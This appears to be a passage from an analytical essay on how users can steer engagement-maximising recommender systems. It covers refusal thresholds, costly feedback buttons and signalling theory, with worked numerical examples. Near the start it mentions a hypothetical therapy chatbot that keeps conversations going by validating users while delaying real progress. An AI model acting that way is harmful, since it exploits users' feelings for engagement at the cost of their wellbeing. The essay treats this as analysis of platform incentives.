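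The learner also updates its belief only on whether the user accepted, not on how long they stayed. This makes no difference in the running example, because everybody stays ten minutes with the singer. If calm listeners stopped listening to her after eight minutes, a learner that used the times could recognise them, but it would still play her, since eight minutes is more than five.

Shirali argues that it is reasonable to assume the learner maximises engagement when a platform profits from interaction. The minutes can also stand for any other payoff to the learner. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating the user's feelings while delaying real progress. Recent industry reports fit the assumption fairly well. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that rewards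 a recommendation partly by the discounted sum of the engagement that follows it, which is close to what Shirali's learner maximises. The system also accounts for behaviour that predicts poor long-term results, and it rewards items that lead people to new interests.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers tuned for engagement over 15 versions. In one version, the score they were optimising rose sharply while actual engagement fell. Shirali's learner always finds the best response, but this example shows that a real learner with the same objective can miss it.

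### The learner's rule

Shirali restricts the strategies in two ways. Users always accept their favourite item, and if they ever refuse the other item, they refuse it often enough to make it the worse choice for the learner. If a calm listener stays ten minutes with the singer and five with their favourite, they must either always accept the singer or refuse her more than half the time.

Under these restrictions, the learner's best response is a linear rule. Each type gets a number h, the learner multiplies it by its current probability for that type, and it offers the singer if the sum is zero or more. For a type that always accepts calm music and accepts the singer with probability f,

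h = (10f − 5) / (1 − gf)

where g is the learner's discount factor. This number compares two ways of treating that type. The learner could open with the singer and keep playing her until the first refusal, or it could play calm music from the start. The difference in total discounted minutes is h.

| Behaviour | h when g = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | +50 |
| Refuses the singer six times in ten | −1.6 |
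| Always refuses the singer | −5 |

The numbers are lopsided because the learner can stop playing the singer after a refusal. If a listener always refuses the singer, the learner loses one five-minute stay and then switches to calm music for good. A listener who accepts everything adds five extra minutes at every step, for a total of 50. The gain from one person who never skips therefore offsets the loss from ten who always do, so it makes sense for a patient learner to try the singer on almost everybody.

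The rule is linear because each type's h depends only on that type's behaviour. The proof uses the restrictions on strategies and assumes there are only two items. With a third item, a user's refusal of the singer would no longer determine what the algorithm should play next.

### When numbers are enough

To redirect the learner from the very first song, calm listeners have to make the whole sum negative. Shirali calls the contribution of all the other types the margin. The steerable set contains every probability of accepting the singer that is low enough to overcome the margin. If the set has any members, it includes zero, so the test is whether calm listeners would succeed by always refusing her. In the example they succeed if

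5 × (share of calm listeners) ≥ margin

Fans of the singer are leaders too, and the margin depends on what they do when they hear calm music. The table shows how common calm listeners must be when there are only these two types of listener.

| Learner's discount factor | Share needed if fans accept calm music | Share needed if fans refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 67% |

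Fans who plan will choose whichever behaviour keeps the singer first, so the higher figure in each row applies. Against a patient learner, they do best by accepting everything. If they refused calm music, the learner could open with it to identify them, losing one stay per fan, and then play them the singer.

Shirali remarks that a more patient learner is easier to steer when the margin is positive. That is true if the margin stays the same. But when fans accept everything, the margin grows with the learner's patience, by enough to make a more patient learner harder to steer.

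If 95% of listeners prefer calm music and g = 0.9, the steerable set runs from 0 to about 0.31. Calm listeners who would accept the singer no more than 31% of the time get calm music from the first song on. They give up nothing because the learner never offers them the singer, so their patience doesn't matter.

This part of the model depends most on commitment and on a learner that knows every strategy. Impatient listeners threaten to refuse the singer, but they would want to accept her if she came on. Shirali's appeal to abundant data doesn't solve this, because a learner that follows the rule never plays the singer to these listeners and so collects no data on whether they would refuse her. A learner that occasionally played her anyway would find that they accept her.

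The types also choose separately, so they can get stuck in a bad outcome. Suppose 5% of listeners are fans and the rest are calm listeners, split equally into two types, office workers and students, all of them impatient. If both types are committed to refusing the singer, everyone gets calm music from the start and neither type has a reason to change. But accepting everything is also an equilibrium, because neither type can shift the learner alone. Users who organised, like those in the campaigns that Fedorova and colleagues describe, could move from the bad outcome to the good one, but the model doesn't allow users to organise.

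### Deriving the five steps

When listeners are split evenly between the two groups, as in the running example, the steerable set is empty. The learner opens with the singer no matter what calm listeners do, and each calm listener has to decide whether to refuse her.

Let r(a) and r(b) be the rewards from the two items and d the listener's discount factor. There are two plans to compare:

accept a for ever: r(a) + d·r(a) + d²·r(a) + … = r(a) / (1 − d)

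refuse a once, then get b: 0 + d·r(b) + d²·r(b) + … = d·r(b) / (1 − d)

Refusing is better when d is greater than r(a)/r(b). In terms of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − d), that means

effective horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Shirali calls the right-hand side the burden of alignment. With rewards of 0.8 and 1, it is 1/0.2 = 5 steps, which includes the present step and the four later steps needed to recover the 0.8.

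An easy way to remember the formula is to compare what a listener loses by refusing or giving in, relative to getting calm music from the start. A listener who refuses once loses one step's worth of calm music, r(b). A listener who gives in loses r(b) − r(a) at every step, and the horizon is the number of steps over which that loss counts.

The next table gives the total discounted reward of three strategies, to show whether a listener does better by refusing only some of the time.

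| Effective horizon | Never refuses | Refuses six times in ten | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 3.20 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 5 steps | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 steps | 8.00 | 8.94 | 9.00 |

Accepting the singer at first and refusing later is never the best strategy. After listeners accept, they face exactly the same choice as before, so if refusing is worthwhile at all, it is best to refuse immediately. Shirali shows that the threshold stays the same if the first item comes up at random, as when somebody lands on a video by chance.

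The number of steps a listener must plan ahead grows quickly as the two rewards get closer. It is more than 10 if the singer is worth 0.9, and more than 20 if she is worth 0.95. The formula doesn't depend on how long listeners stay. If everyone stayed an hour with the singer instead of ten minutes, calm listeners would find it harder to overcome the margin, but once the steerable set is empty, the threshold is still five steps.

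Moreishness can still change the burden by changing the rewards. Kleinberg and colleagues' formula gives how much a visit is worth, so it can supply the rewards in Shirali's formula. In this example, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, as before. Item b has no moreishness, so a visit is worth 5 and lasts 5 items on average. Item a differs from item b only in moreishness.

| Moreishness of item a | Average length of a visit | Worth to the user | Horizon needed to refuse it |
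|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.25 items | 4.75 | 20 visits |
| 0.33 | 5.5 items | 4.5 | 10 visits |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 | 5 visits |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 | 1.25 visits |

Even someone who barely plans ahead can easily refuse content that wastes most of a visit. Content that wastes a little of each visit is the hardest to steer away from, because each refusal gives up nearly a full visit's enjoyment for a very small gain on each later visit. A high burden therefore means that the harm per visit is too small for most people to bother with, though that harm can still add up over years of use.

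### Leading towards the learner's goal

A calm listener with a horizon of four steps is a leader in Shirali's game, but the best strategy they can commit to is to accept everything, as a naive user does. The learner responds by playing the singer for ever and gets its ten minutes each time. Shirali describes the algorithm as aligning such users to its own objective. Moving first gives them influence, but they would give up more by using it than they think they would gain. Because they accept everything, they also add as much to the margin as fans do, which makes it harder for other calm listeners to get calm music from the start.

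To measure how much reward a user loses through impatience, Shirali adds up rewards without discounting. He defines regret as the difference between a user's total and that of an infinitely patient user of the same type. Over 100 steps, a patient calm listener gets 99, having lost one step to the refusal, while an impatient one gets 80. Over 1,000 steps, the totals are 999 and 800. The impatient listener's regret grows by 0.2 per step. Regret is called constant if it stops growing, which happens when a user takes only a fixed number of steps to redirect the learner.

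Shirali states that calm listeners have constant regret if and only if their horizon exceeds the threshold. The "only if" is too strong, because even impatient calm listeners get calm music from the start if they are common enough. His proof covers the case where calm listeners are a small part of the population. The threshold is best understood as the patience that protects users no matter how rare their preference is.

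### What the threshold leaves out

Shirali acknowledges that users in his model know their rewards, that the learner knows their strategies, and that nobody produces new content. He defends the model in general terms, arguing that platforms face a vast number of design choices and that a formal model helps to see the trade-offs between them. That is a good reason to trust the direction of the results, such as the burden growing as the rewards converge, but a weaker reason to trust the figure of five steps.

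This result depends mainly on one refusal being enough to redirect the algorithm. One is enough in the model because fans never refuse the singer, so anyone who does must prefer calm music. Real fans sometimes skip her too, which is why the learner in the earlier version of the example needed three skips when few listeners preferred calm music. A listener who has to refuse n times in a row gains only if d^n is greater than r(a)/r(b).

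| Refusals needed | Horizon needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 steps |
| 2 | 9.5 steps |
| 3 | 14 steps |
| 10 | 45 steps |

The same table shows what could happen with more than two items. If the catalogue has ten distracting singers and the learner tries each in turn, a listener has to refuse all ten before the calm music starts. A learner that grouped similar singers would need fewer refusals.

The formula also assumes that once the listener gets calm music, it continues indefinitely. But a person's type can change between visits, so the learner in the model starts each visit with the same initial belief. A listener who wants calm music therefore has to refuse the singer again every morning. In a visit of N steps, refusing gives a total payoff of N − 1 and accepting gives 0.8N, so even a perfectly patient listener gains from refusing only if the visit lasts more than five steps. Listeners would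 not have to repeat the refusal if the service remembered what each of them wants at work.

Another assumption works in the opposite direction. Shirali's users discount between items but not during them, so ten minutes of the singer and five minutes of calm music both count as one step. In a fixed working day, a listener can fit in twice as many stays with calm music as with the singer. Suppose instead that the listener discounts every five minutes and that a refusal means five minutes of silence. Refusing is then worthwhile when d(1 + d) is greater than 0.8, which requires a horizon of only about 2.1 five-minute steps. An analyst must therefore decide what counts as a step before comparing the burden with measured patience.

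Users' knowledge of their own rewards matters most when the rewards are close. A listener who overrates the singer, at 0.9 instead of 0.8, will conclude that refusing takes twice as much patience as it does. Someone who has never worked to calm music doesn't know r(b) and may see no reason to refuse.

System 2 may also be less rational than Shirali assumes. In his model, temptation affects only how long people stay. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), it also affects what they choose, because users weigh both an item's lasting value, which the paper calls enrichment, and its immediate pull. Adding this effect to the running example raises the burden. If temptation makes a listener choose as though the singer were worth 0.9, when she is still worth only 0.8 to them, they need a horizon of 10 steps. If it makes her seem worth 1 or more, no horizon is long enough. An observer who saw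 this listener repeatedly accept the singer could easily attribute it to impatience.

Finally, the two items never change, whereas real musicians and video makers respond to what a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations on a platform that ranks by engagement. Each creator can invest in quality, which users like, or in tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks raise it with less effort. A user accepts any item that is no worse than doing something else.

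In equilibrium, higher-quality items also tend to contain more tricks, because people put up with more annoyance from something good. The researchers found the same pattern in a set of Twitter data. Making tricks harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people consume, since creators then need less quality to make up for them. Users can end up worse off than if the platform had picked at random from everything they would accept. The platform can also get less engagement than it would by ranking on quality.

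The users in that model are naive, so it can't show how creators would respond to listeners who refuse things on purpose. But it gives a reason to doubt that r(a) and r(b) would stay at 0.8 and 1. If the makers of calm music added hooks to compete with the singer, and the value of a stay with that music fell from 1 to 0.9, the burden would rise from 5 steps to 9.

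## Adding a costly signal and computing what it saves

A calm listener who skips the singer gives up 0.8 because refusing songs is the only way to tell the learner anything. Shirali therefore adds a button for showing disinterest. Pressing it brings no reward and lowers the user's payoff by c, and the learner sees every press. For each item, a user now chooses how often to accept it and how often to press the button, and can do both at once.

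Shirali again restricts the strategies. Users never press the button when the learner offers their favourite item, and they press it for the other item only if they also refuse that item often enough to make it the worse choice for the learner. For a calm listener, this means refusing the singer more than half the time.

### The new threshold

Take a calm listener whose steerable set is empty, so the singer comes on first whatever they do. Shirali proves that if the button is cheap enough, this listener does one of two things. A sufficiently patient listener presses the button whenever the singer comes on, and accepts her just under half the time. A less patient one accepts everything and never presses. (One corollary in the paper prints this condition the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof agree.)

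One press is enough, because only calm listeners press the button when they hear the singer. The learner switches to calm music at the next step, even if the listener accepted her this time. Let k be the expected stay with b divided by the expected stay with a, here 5/10 = 0.5. The two plans are worth

accept a for ever: r(a) / (1 − d)

press, and accept a with probability k: k·r(a) − c + d·r(b) / (1 − d)

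The second plan is better when

effective horizon > (r(b) − k·r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

The numerator is again the loss at the first step, compared with getting calm music from the start. This loss was r(b) without the button, but now the listener keeps a share k of the singer's value and loses c. In the running example, the required horizon is 3 + 5c.

| Cost of pressing | Loss at the first step | Horizon needed |
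|---|---|---|
| No button | 1.00 | 5 steps |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 5 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 4 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 3.25 steps |
| Close to 0 | 0.60 | 3 steps |

The button stops helping at a cost of 0.4 because it saves only 0.4 in enjoyment. At any higher cost, a patient listener would do better to skip the singer outright, which gives the learner just as much information. Costs and rewards are in the same units, so a cost of 0.05 is a twentieth of the value of a calm session.

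The button most helps listeners with horizons between 3.25 and 5 steps, who will press it but wouldn't skip a song. For a listener with a horizon of four steps, accepting everything is worth 3.20, always skipping 3.00, and pressing 3.35. Over 100 steps without discounting, the button raises this listener's total from 80 to 99.35. A very patient listener, who would have skipped the singer anyway, gains only 0.35.

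### What a free button can't fix

A free button still leaves a burden of three steps because it solves only the information problem, which is that the learner lacks information about the listener's type. The learner and the listener also have conflicting goals. A learner that maximises minutes recommends the singer even to someone it has identified as preferring calm music. That conflict remains until the listener spends less time with the singer by refusing some of her songs.

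Fans of the singer have only the information problem. Say that 95% of listeners prefer calm music and the service opens with it. A fan values the singer at 1 and calm music at 0.8. The fan can press the button and still enjoy the calm session, because the learner is glad to play the singer to anyone who always accepts her. With c = 0.05, this pays for any fan with a horizon above 1.25 steps, while a calm listener in the opposite position needs 3.25. (Read literally, Shirali's theorem tells fans to accept calm music with probability 2. The calculation here caps it at 1.)

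Calm listeners would be in the same position as these fans if the learner maximised their reward instead of their minutes. The next table covers the case where such a learner still opens with the singer, perhaps because most listeners are fans.

| What the learner maximises | No button | Button costing 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 5 steps | 3.25 steps |
| The user's reward | 5 steps | 1.25 steps |

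Changing the learner's objective doesn't help calm listeners if they still have to skip a song to identify themselves. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, reaches a similar view. It argues that a recommender can't infer people's preferences about their own desires from behaviour, and that one designed to serve those preferences could hardly avoid asking users what they want.

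*Recommendation and Temptation* designs a recommender with the better objective. It learns from both choices and ratings, on the assumption that ratings reflect an item's lasting value more than choices do because people rate more deliberately. Temptation can still influence ratings. In simulations based on real film ratings, this recommender gave users more lasting value than recommenders that used only ratings or only clicks. However, the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation had not affected the film ratings.

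Even a recommender with the right objective has to offer things people will choose. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. This problem doesn't arise in the running example because calm listeners always accept calm music.

### Refusing before the learner has responded

The cost that remains for calm listeners also depends on the restriction in Shirali's model that a user must have the same probability of accepting an item before and after a press. A calm listener therefore has to start refusing the singer at once to make her unattractive later.

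Suppose listeners could instead press the button, enjoy the first session with the singer, and commit to refusing her after that. A learner that knew this would switch to calm music after the press, so the listener would never have to carry out the threat to refuse her. The burden would fall to 1.25 steps, the same as with a learner that shares the listener's goal.

This requires a strong commitment. A listener with a horizon of two steps would want to accept the singer if she came on again, so the threat to refuse her would fail if the learner tested it. Shirali's restriction at least makes listeners show that they will refuse her.

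### How long people stay

Once there is a button, the threshold also depends on how long people stay, because k determines how often the listener has to refuse. If everyone stayed an hour with the singer instead of ten minutes, calm listeners would have to refuse her more than eleven times in twelve. A free button would then reduce the burden only from 5 steps to about 4.7, and no one would press a button that cost more than 0.07.

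The button has a much larger effect when the two items are nearly alike. The next table uses the earlier content that differed only in moreishness, where a visit with item b was worth 5 and lasted five items. Pressing the button costs 0.25, again a twentieth of a good visit.

| Moreishness of item a | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 visits | 2.9 visits |
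| 0.33 | 10 visits | 2.3 visits |
| 0.5 | 5 visits | 1.9 visits |
| 0.8 | 1.25 visits | 1.2 visits |

The button saves most on content that wastes only a little of each visit. At a moreishness of 0.2, item a holds people only 5% longer than item b, so the learner drops item a if users refuse it slightly more than one time in twenty. The user signals with the button and sacrifices almost nothing. This assumes the learner can detect such a small difference and acts on it.

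Data from Instagram suggest that the gap in viewing time can be modest. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that shows people the interests it has inferred about them and lets them add or suppress interests in words. Users who had declared at least one interest liked videos that matched a declared interest 11.55% of the time, against 9.90% for other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time per video shown on the matching videos.

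A learner that counted only minutes would therefore favour the other videos, even though people more often liked the ones they had asked for. If the gap between the singer and calm music were also 10%, k would be 0.9, and a button costing 0.05 would reduce the burden to 1.65 steps. However, the comparison isn't randomised, and the system may choose videos less well for an interest someone has only just declared, so the shorter viewing time doesn't necessarily mean that the other videos were more tempting.

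### Why a cheaper button works better

Shirali's button doesn't need a cost to work as a signal, unlike education in Spence's job market. Even if the button is free, fans have no reason to press it when the singer comes on, because the learner would respond by playing them calm music. System 1 can't press it either, since in the model it decides only how long to stay.

This is a reading of the model that Shirali doesn't spell out, but the proofs support it. The cost c appears in the user's payoff but not in the learner's. The learner's rule depends on how often each type accepts and presses, regardless of c. Shirali assumes that users never press for their favourite item, but fans offered the singer would behave that way even without the assumption.

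The cost therefore deters only calm listeners with horizons between 3 and 3 + 5c steps. They would have pressed a free button, and the learner doesn't need to exclude them. Shirali mentions a challenging task as another way for users to show effort, but by this formula a single click would be better.

The threshold applies to listeners who can't avoid hearing the singer first. The inequality in the theorem implies that pressing shrinks the steerable set, although Shirali states that pressing can enlarge it. If 95% of listeners prefer calm music and the learner's discount factor is 0.9, calm listeners who always press can accept the singer at most 24% of the time, down from 31%. When these listeners always press, the learner risks only one song by trying the singer, so it tries her more readily.

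A single group of calm listeners can leave the button alone, but two groups can get stuck. Suppose everyone plans more than five steps ahead in the earlier example with 5% fans and equal numbers of office workers and students. Without a button, calm listeners would skip the singer whenever they heard her, and the two groups together are large enough that this would make the learner open with calm music.

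With a button, there is a second equilibrium, in which both groups press it and accept the singer just under half the time. This barely influences the learner's choice of first song, and neither group can change that choice alone, so every visit opens with the singer. With c = 0.05, each calm listener loses 0.65 per visit. A low-cost button is still better than a higher-cost one that people would use, but for very patient listeners it can be worse than no button.

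### More items, and learners that don't respond

Pressing the button against one item amounts to requesting the other when there are only two, but in a larger catalogue a press may rule out only one singer. If the service tries ten distracting singers in turn and the listener presses the button for each, the listener needs a planning horizon of about 28 steps. That is shorter than the 45 steps needed when skipping is the only signal, but still long.

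A signal that covers a whole category would bring the burden back to 3.25 steps. Guo and colleagues describe such a system, in which users can name a subject instead of reacting to one video after another, and each edit stays in place until the user changes it. A listener who has to press again every morning gains from pressing only if the visit lasts more than 3.25 steps. If the system remembers the request, the gains from many short visits can add up to more than the effort of making it.

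If the learner ignores the button, pressing it is a pure loss and the burden returns to 5 steps. A listener who wrongly believes the learner heeds the button can end up worse off than one who never tries to steer. With a horizon of four steps and c = 0.05, the listener expects 3.35 from pressing and accepting half the time. But the learner responds only to the refusals, so it keeps offering the singer until the listener happens to refuse her. The plan is therefore worth 2.96, less than the 3.20 from accepting everything.

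Real platforms fall between ignoring such signals and following them fully. On TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that in most test runs, explicit signals of disinterest reduced videos on an unwanted topic more than implicit ones did. On Instagram, much of the response to a declared interest comes from components Meta's engineers built for this, such as reserved places near the top of the feed. When Guo and colleagues switched these components off for randomly chosen users, the share of new interests that received a matching video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points.

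## Setting the cost so that the signal separates preferences

Fans of the singer would not press Shirali's button even if it were free, because they don't want the calm music it brings. A cost is useful when people without the preference would also like what the signal brings. Suppose the music service offers to drop its adverts for anyone who needs to concentrate. Nearly everybody dislikes adverts, so nearly everybody will say "I'm working" if that is enough to remove them.

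Call the people the service wants to find the true type, and the others who would like the same treatment imitators. A signal separates the two groups if

gain to the true type ≥ cost to the true type

gain to an imitator ≤ cost to an imitator

In the best-known example from Spence's 1973 article, employers pay 2 to applicants with at least y units of education and 1 to everybody else, so meeting the requirement raises any applicant's pay by 1. A unit of education costs productive applicants 0.5 and the others 1. The conditions become 1 ≥ 0.5y for productive applicants and 1 ≤ y for the others, so any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups. Everybody would meet a requirement below 1 unit, and nobody would meet one above 2.

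This range exists because each extra unit of education costs productive applicants less. Economists call this property single crossing because, if you plot the pay that would just compensate each group for each amount of education, a curve for one group crosses a curve for the other only once. Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that if the property holds and the decision-maker wants to give more to higher types, there is an equilibrium that reveals everyone's type exactly. Committing to a different rule in advance couldn't make the decisions more accurate.

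A signal can also separate users who gain different amounts from sending it. If a day without adverts is worth 3 to someone who is working and 1 to a casual listener, only the person working will complete a set-up task that costs everybody 2. But people at work are also short of time. If the task costs them 4 and costs casual listeners 0.5, only the casual listeners will complete it, and the service will drop the adverts for the people who value that less.

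The lowest cost that still separates the groups is best. A productive applicant has a net payoff of 1.5 if employers require one unit of education and 1 if they require two, though employers learn the same thing in both cases.

### The same person, rested and tired

The two conditions can also apply to one person at different times. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from data. Suppose a listener has a discount factor of 0.9 when rested and 0.5 when tired, which means planning about ten steps ahead or about two. A signal replaces the singer with calm music from the next step on, and calm music is worth 0.2 more per step. (This leaves out the refusals that a learner interested only in minutes would also require.)

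gain when rested = 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.8

gain when tired = 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5² + …) = 0.2

Any cost between 0.2 and 1.8 separates the two states, but they differ only in how patient the listener is. The listener prefers calm music by the same 0.2 in both, so the signal doesn't identify what the listener wants on reflection.

In general, a listener sends the signal if

extra value per step × (effective horizon − 1) > cost

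A service that sees only whether somebody sent the signal can't separate the three quantities in this formula. The table shows six listeners who all prefer calm music and face the same short task.

| Listener | Extra value per step | Horizon | Total gain | Cost of the task to them | Sends the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, with time to spare | 0.2 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
| Impatient | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
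| Impatient, but finds the task easy | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Patient, but very busy | 0.2 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | No |
| Impatient, with a strong preference | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| Patient, with a weak preference | 0.12 | 10 | 1.08 | 1 | Yes |

The last two rows are the most worrying for a designer. Calm music matters over six times as much to the fifth listener as to the sixth, yet only the sixth asks for it. If the service assumes that listeners who don't ask are content, it will neglect the people who would gain the most at each step.

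The service could do better if it measured patience separately, because the strength of preference needed to justify a given cost depends on how far ahead a listener plans. When a listener who plans ten steps ahead accepts a cost of 1, the service learns that calm music is worth at least 0.11 more per step to them. When a listener who plans two steps ahead accepts the same cost, the difference is at least 1 per step.

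A cost meant to stop impulsive requests also has to be felt when the person makes the request. Suppose the service charges a fee of 1 but collects it ten steps later. The fee then feels like 0.35 to the rested listener and about 0.001 to the tired one, and both will agree to it.

### When the signal measures the wrong thing

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a general account of what goes wrong when people's costs differ for reasons the observer doesn't care about. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

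On a music service, a listener's natural action might be how often they would press "more like this" without expecting anything in return. If the service gives each press more influence, people who press readily will press much more often, and the count will increasingly measure how readily someone presses. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for those who already see it. If a second company began using the same presses, the music service might learn less from them.

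*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* asks how strongly a decision-maker should react to such behaviour. In its model

behaviour = natural action + m × w × gaming ability

where w is the weight that the decision-maker puts on behaviour and m is how easy the behaviour is to manipulate. The next table works through a case in which gaming ability is unrelated to natural actions. The errors are average squared errors, as a share of what the service would get by ignoring behaviour altogether, and they assume that it corrects for the average amount of gaming.

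| Weight the service uses | Weight that would fit the resulting data best | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

A service that retrains until nothing changes settles on a weight of 0.7 for the signal. It would make smaller errors at 0.6, although its own data would then seem to show that it was underusing the signal. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than the one retraining settles on, at least for linear rules and a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy. In practice, a service with a costly button should count each press for somewhat less than the data would justify.

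Words can also be a costly signal if people feel uncomfortable about lying. But Kartik's 2009 model of communication with lying costs shows that people may exaggerate despite the discomfort. Suppose listeners rate how much they want calm music from 0 to 10, and everyone adds two points. A service that knows this subtracts two, so someone whose true rating is 5 says 7 and is treated as a 5. A listener who stopped exaggerating while others continued would be worse off, because the service would treat an honest 5 as a 3.

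This stops working at the top of the scale, where people whose true ratings are 8, 9 and 10 all say 10. It also works only if everyone exaggerates equally. A more honest person whose true rating is 7 can give the same answer as a less honest person whose true rating is 5, so the rating reflects honesty as well as taste.

### Do honest signals have to be costly?

Biologists have long argued over whether animal signals must be costly to be honest. Zahavi's handicap principle holds that they must, so that a peacock's train would show quality because a weak bird couldn't sustain one. Many biologists accepted the principle after Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it.

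Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that the model shows no such thing. They consider a signaller, such as a hungry chick, that asks for an amount z of some resource. The receiver, here a parent, does best by giving z*. The chick gets a benefit B from the food, plus a term T that covers everything else signalling does to its prospects. The chick will ask for exactly z* if T has the form

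T = D − B′ × (z − z*) − (½B″ + e) × (z − z*)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at z*, and e is any positive number. The B′ term cancels what the chick would gain by asking for a little more, and the squared term makes every departure from z* a loss. D is what an honest chick gains or loses by signalling, and nothing in the conditions for honesty restricts it. It can be negative (a cost), zero, or even positive.

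For example, let each unit of food be worth 1, with z* = 3, e = 0.5 and D = 0. A chick that asks for 3 ends up with 3, and one that asks for 2 or 4 ends up with 2.5, so honesty is best even though requests have no cost. If every request had a cost of 2, all three results would fall by 2, and honesty would still be best by the same 0.5. A large enough cost would stop the chick from asking at all.

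According to Számadó and colleagues, Grafen's conclusion came from two further assumptions: that stronger signals always cost more, and that the lowest-quality signallers incur no cost. They also cite evidence that peacocks' trains don't hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. Begging calls also seem to cost chicks much less than biologists often assumed. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, likewise attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

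The mathematical point is sound and also applies to Spence's conditions. The imitator must face a high enough cost, but the true type need not bear any. However, Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only honest equilibria and can't be used to show that signallers will ever reach one. A platform would also have to find a penalty that falls only on people who exaggerate, without knowing who they are.

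The service could tie the benefit to something that only people with the claimed preference want, for example by dropping its adverts only while it plays calm music. Suppose that, at each step, having no adverts is worth 0.1 to everyone, and calm music is worth 0.2 more than the singer to people who are working and 0.2 less to her fans. Workers then gain 0.3 per step by asking for calm music, and fans lose 0.1. The request can be free, and it separates the groups however patient or busy their members are, because nobody has to give up anything now for a later reward. This approach fails for fans who hate adverts enough to put up with the music, and for anyone who can mute it.

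### What the waste buys

If no such tie is available, honest people will have to bear some of the cost, and the information may not be worth it. Spence's example shows this. Suppose half the applicants are productive and education doesn't improve anyone's work. Without education, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the cheapest education requirement that separates the groups, productive applicants get 2 but spend 0.5, which leaves them with the same 1.5, while the others drop to 1. Signalling in this example therefore makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

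*Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008) is about how to allocate something when people can prove their need only by wasting effort or time, or by accepting worse service. Hartline and Roughgarden judge a method by the total value that people receive minus everything those people lose to get it.

Suppose a music service has one human curator, who has time to help only one of two listeners. The help is worth v1 to one listener and a smaller amount, v2, to the other. If they compete by wasting effort, the second gives up once the effort outweighs v2, so the first wins and is left with v1 − v2. A lottery wastes no effort and yields (v1 + v2)/2 on average. The lottery is better unless the help is worth at least three times as much to one listener as to the other. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the contest yields 0.33 on average and the lottery 0.5. If the winner could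 pay money to somebody instead of wasting effort, the average total would be 0.67, including what the recipient gains.

Burning does better when a few people need something far more than everyone else. With many participants, its worst-case loss compared with using money grows only with the logarithm of their number, whereas the loss can grow in proportion to that number without payments of any kind. Hartline and Roughgarden also show that a simple scheme comes close to the best burning can achieve. The designer sets one fixed cost, approaches people in random order, and serves those who accept until nothing is left.

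Their analysis assumes that the designer knows how much value each person loses by wasting effort. The designer doesn't know this when people's costs differ for reasons unrelated to their preferences. The analysis also concerns scarce goods. Calm music isn't scarce, so a service that offers it doesn't need a contest and should account only for senders' costs and mistaken requests.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports a field experiment in Indonesia that shows how effort works as a screen. The researchers worked with the government on a programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In 200 villages, officials chose households to visit, gave them a test based on their possessions, and enrolled those who passed. In another 200, families who wanted the money had to travel up to a few kilometres and wait in line to take the same test.

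The need to apply discouraged richer families much more than poorer ones. The 2013 draft of *Self-Targeting* gives the details:

| Position in the range of household consumption | Share that applied |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very poor) | 61% |
| Middle | 39% |
| 75th percentile | 21% |
| 95th percentile | 10% |

Among the poorest 5%, 16% received benefits where families had to apply, compared with 7% under automatic enrolment. In the richer half, 1% received benefits where families had to apply, compared with 2.5% under automatic enrolment. Alatas and colleagues calculate that, for the same budget, the application process would reduce the poverty gap by 29% to 41% more, even after counting households' costs of applying.

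The application process cost households in the 200 villages about $70,000 in total, compared with $1.2 million a year in benefits. But people who received nothing bore 87% of that cost, and about four in ten of the very poorest never applied.

This result doesn't seem to fit the usual explanation, that an hour of waiting costs the rich more. When the researchers moved the registration site from an average of 1.9 kilometres away to 0.3, about 15% more households applied, but the mix of rich and poor didn't detectably change. Distance may not even be a greater burden for the rich, since they can take a bus while the poor walk.

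The test that followed the application separated the groups. The very poorest rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, and people with more than twice the target income had a 5% to 10% chance. A successful application was worth about $780 over six years, so spending half a day applying was worth an expected $312 at most to a very poor family and $39 to $78 to a better-off one. A small cost worked because the later test left better-off families little to gain by applying, and raising the cost added nothing. A music service could copy this by asking for one click and checking the next day whether the listener was happy with the result.

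### Effort that AI makes cheap

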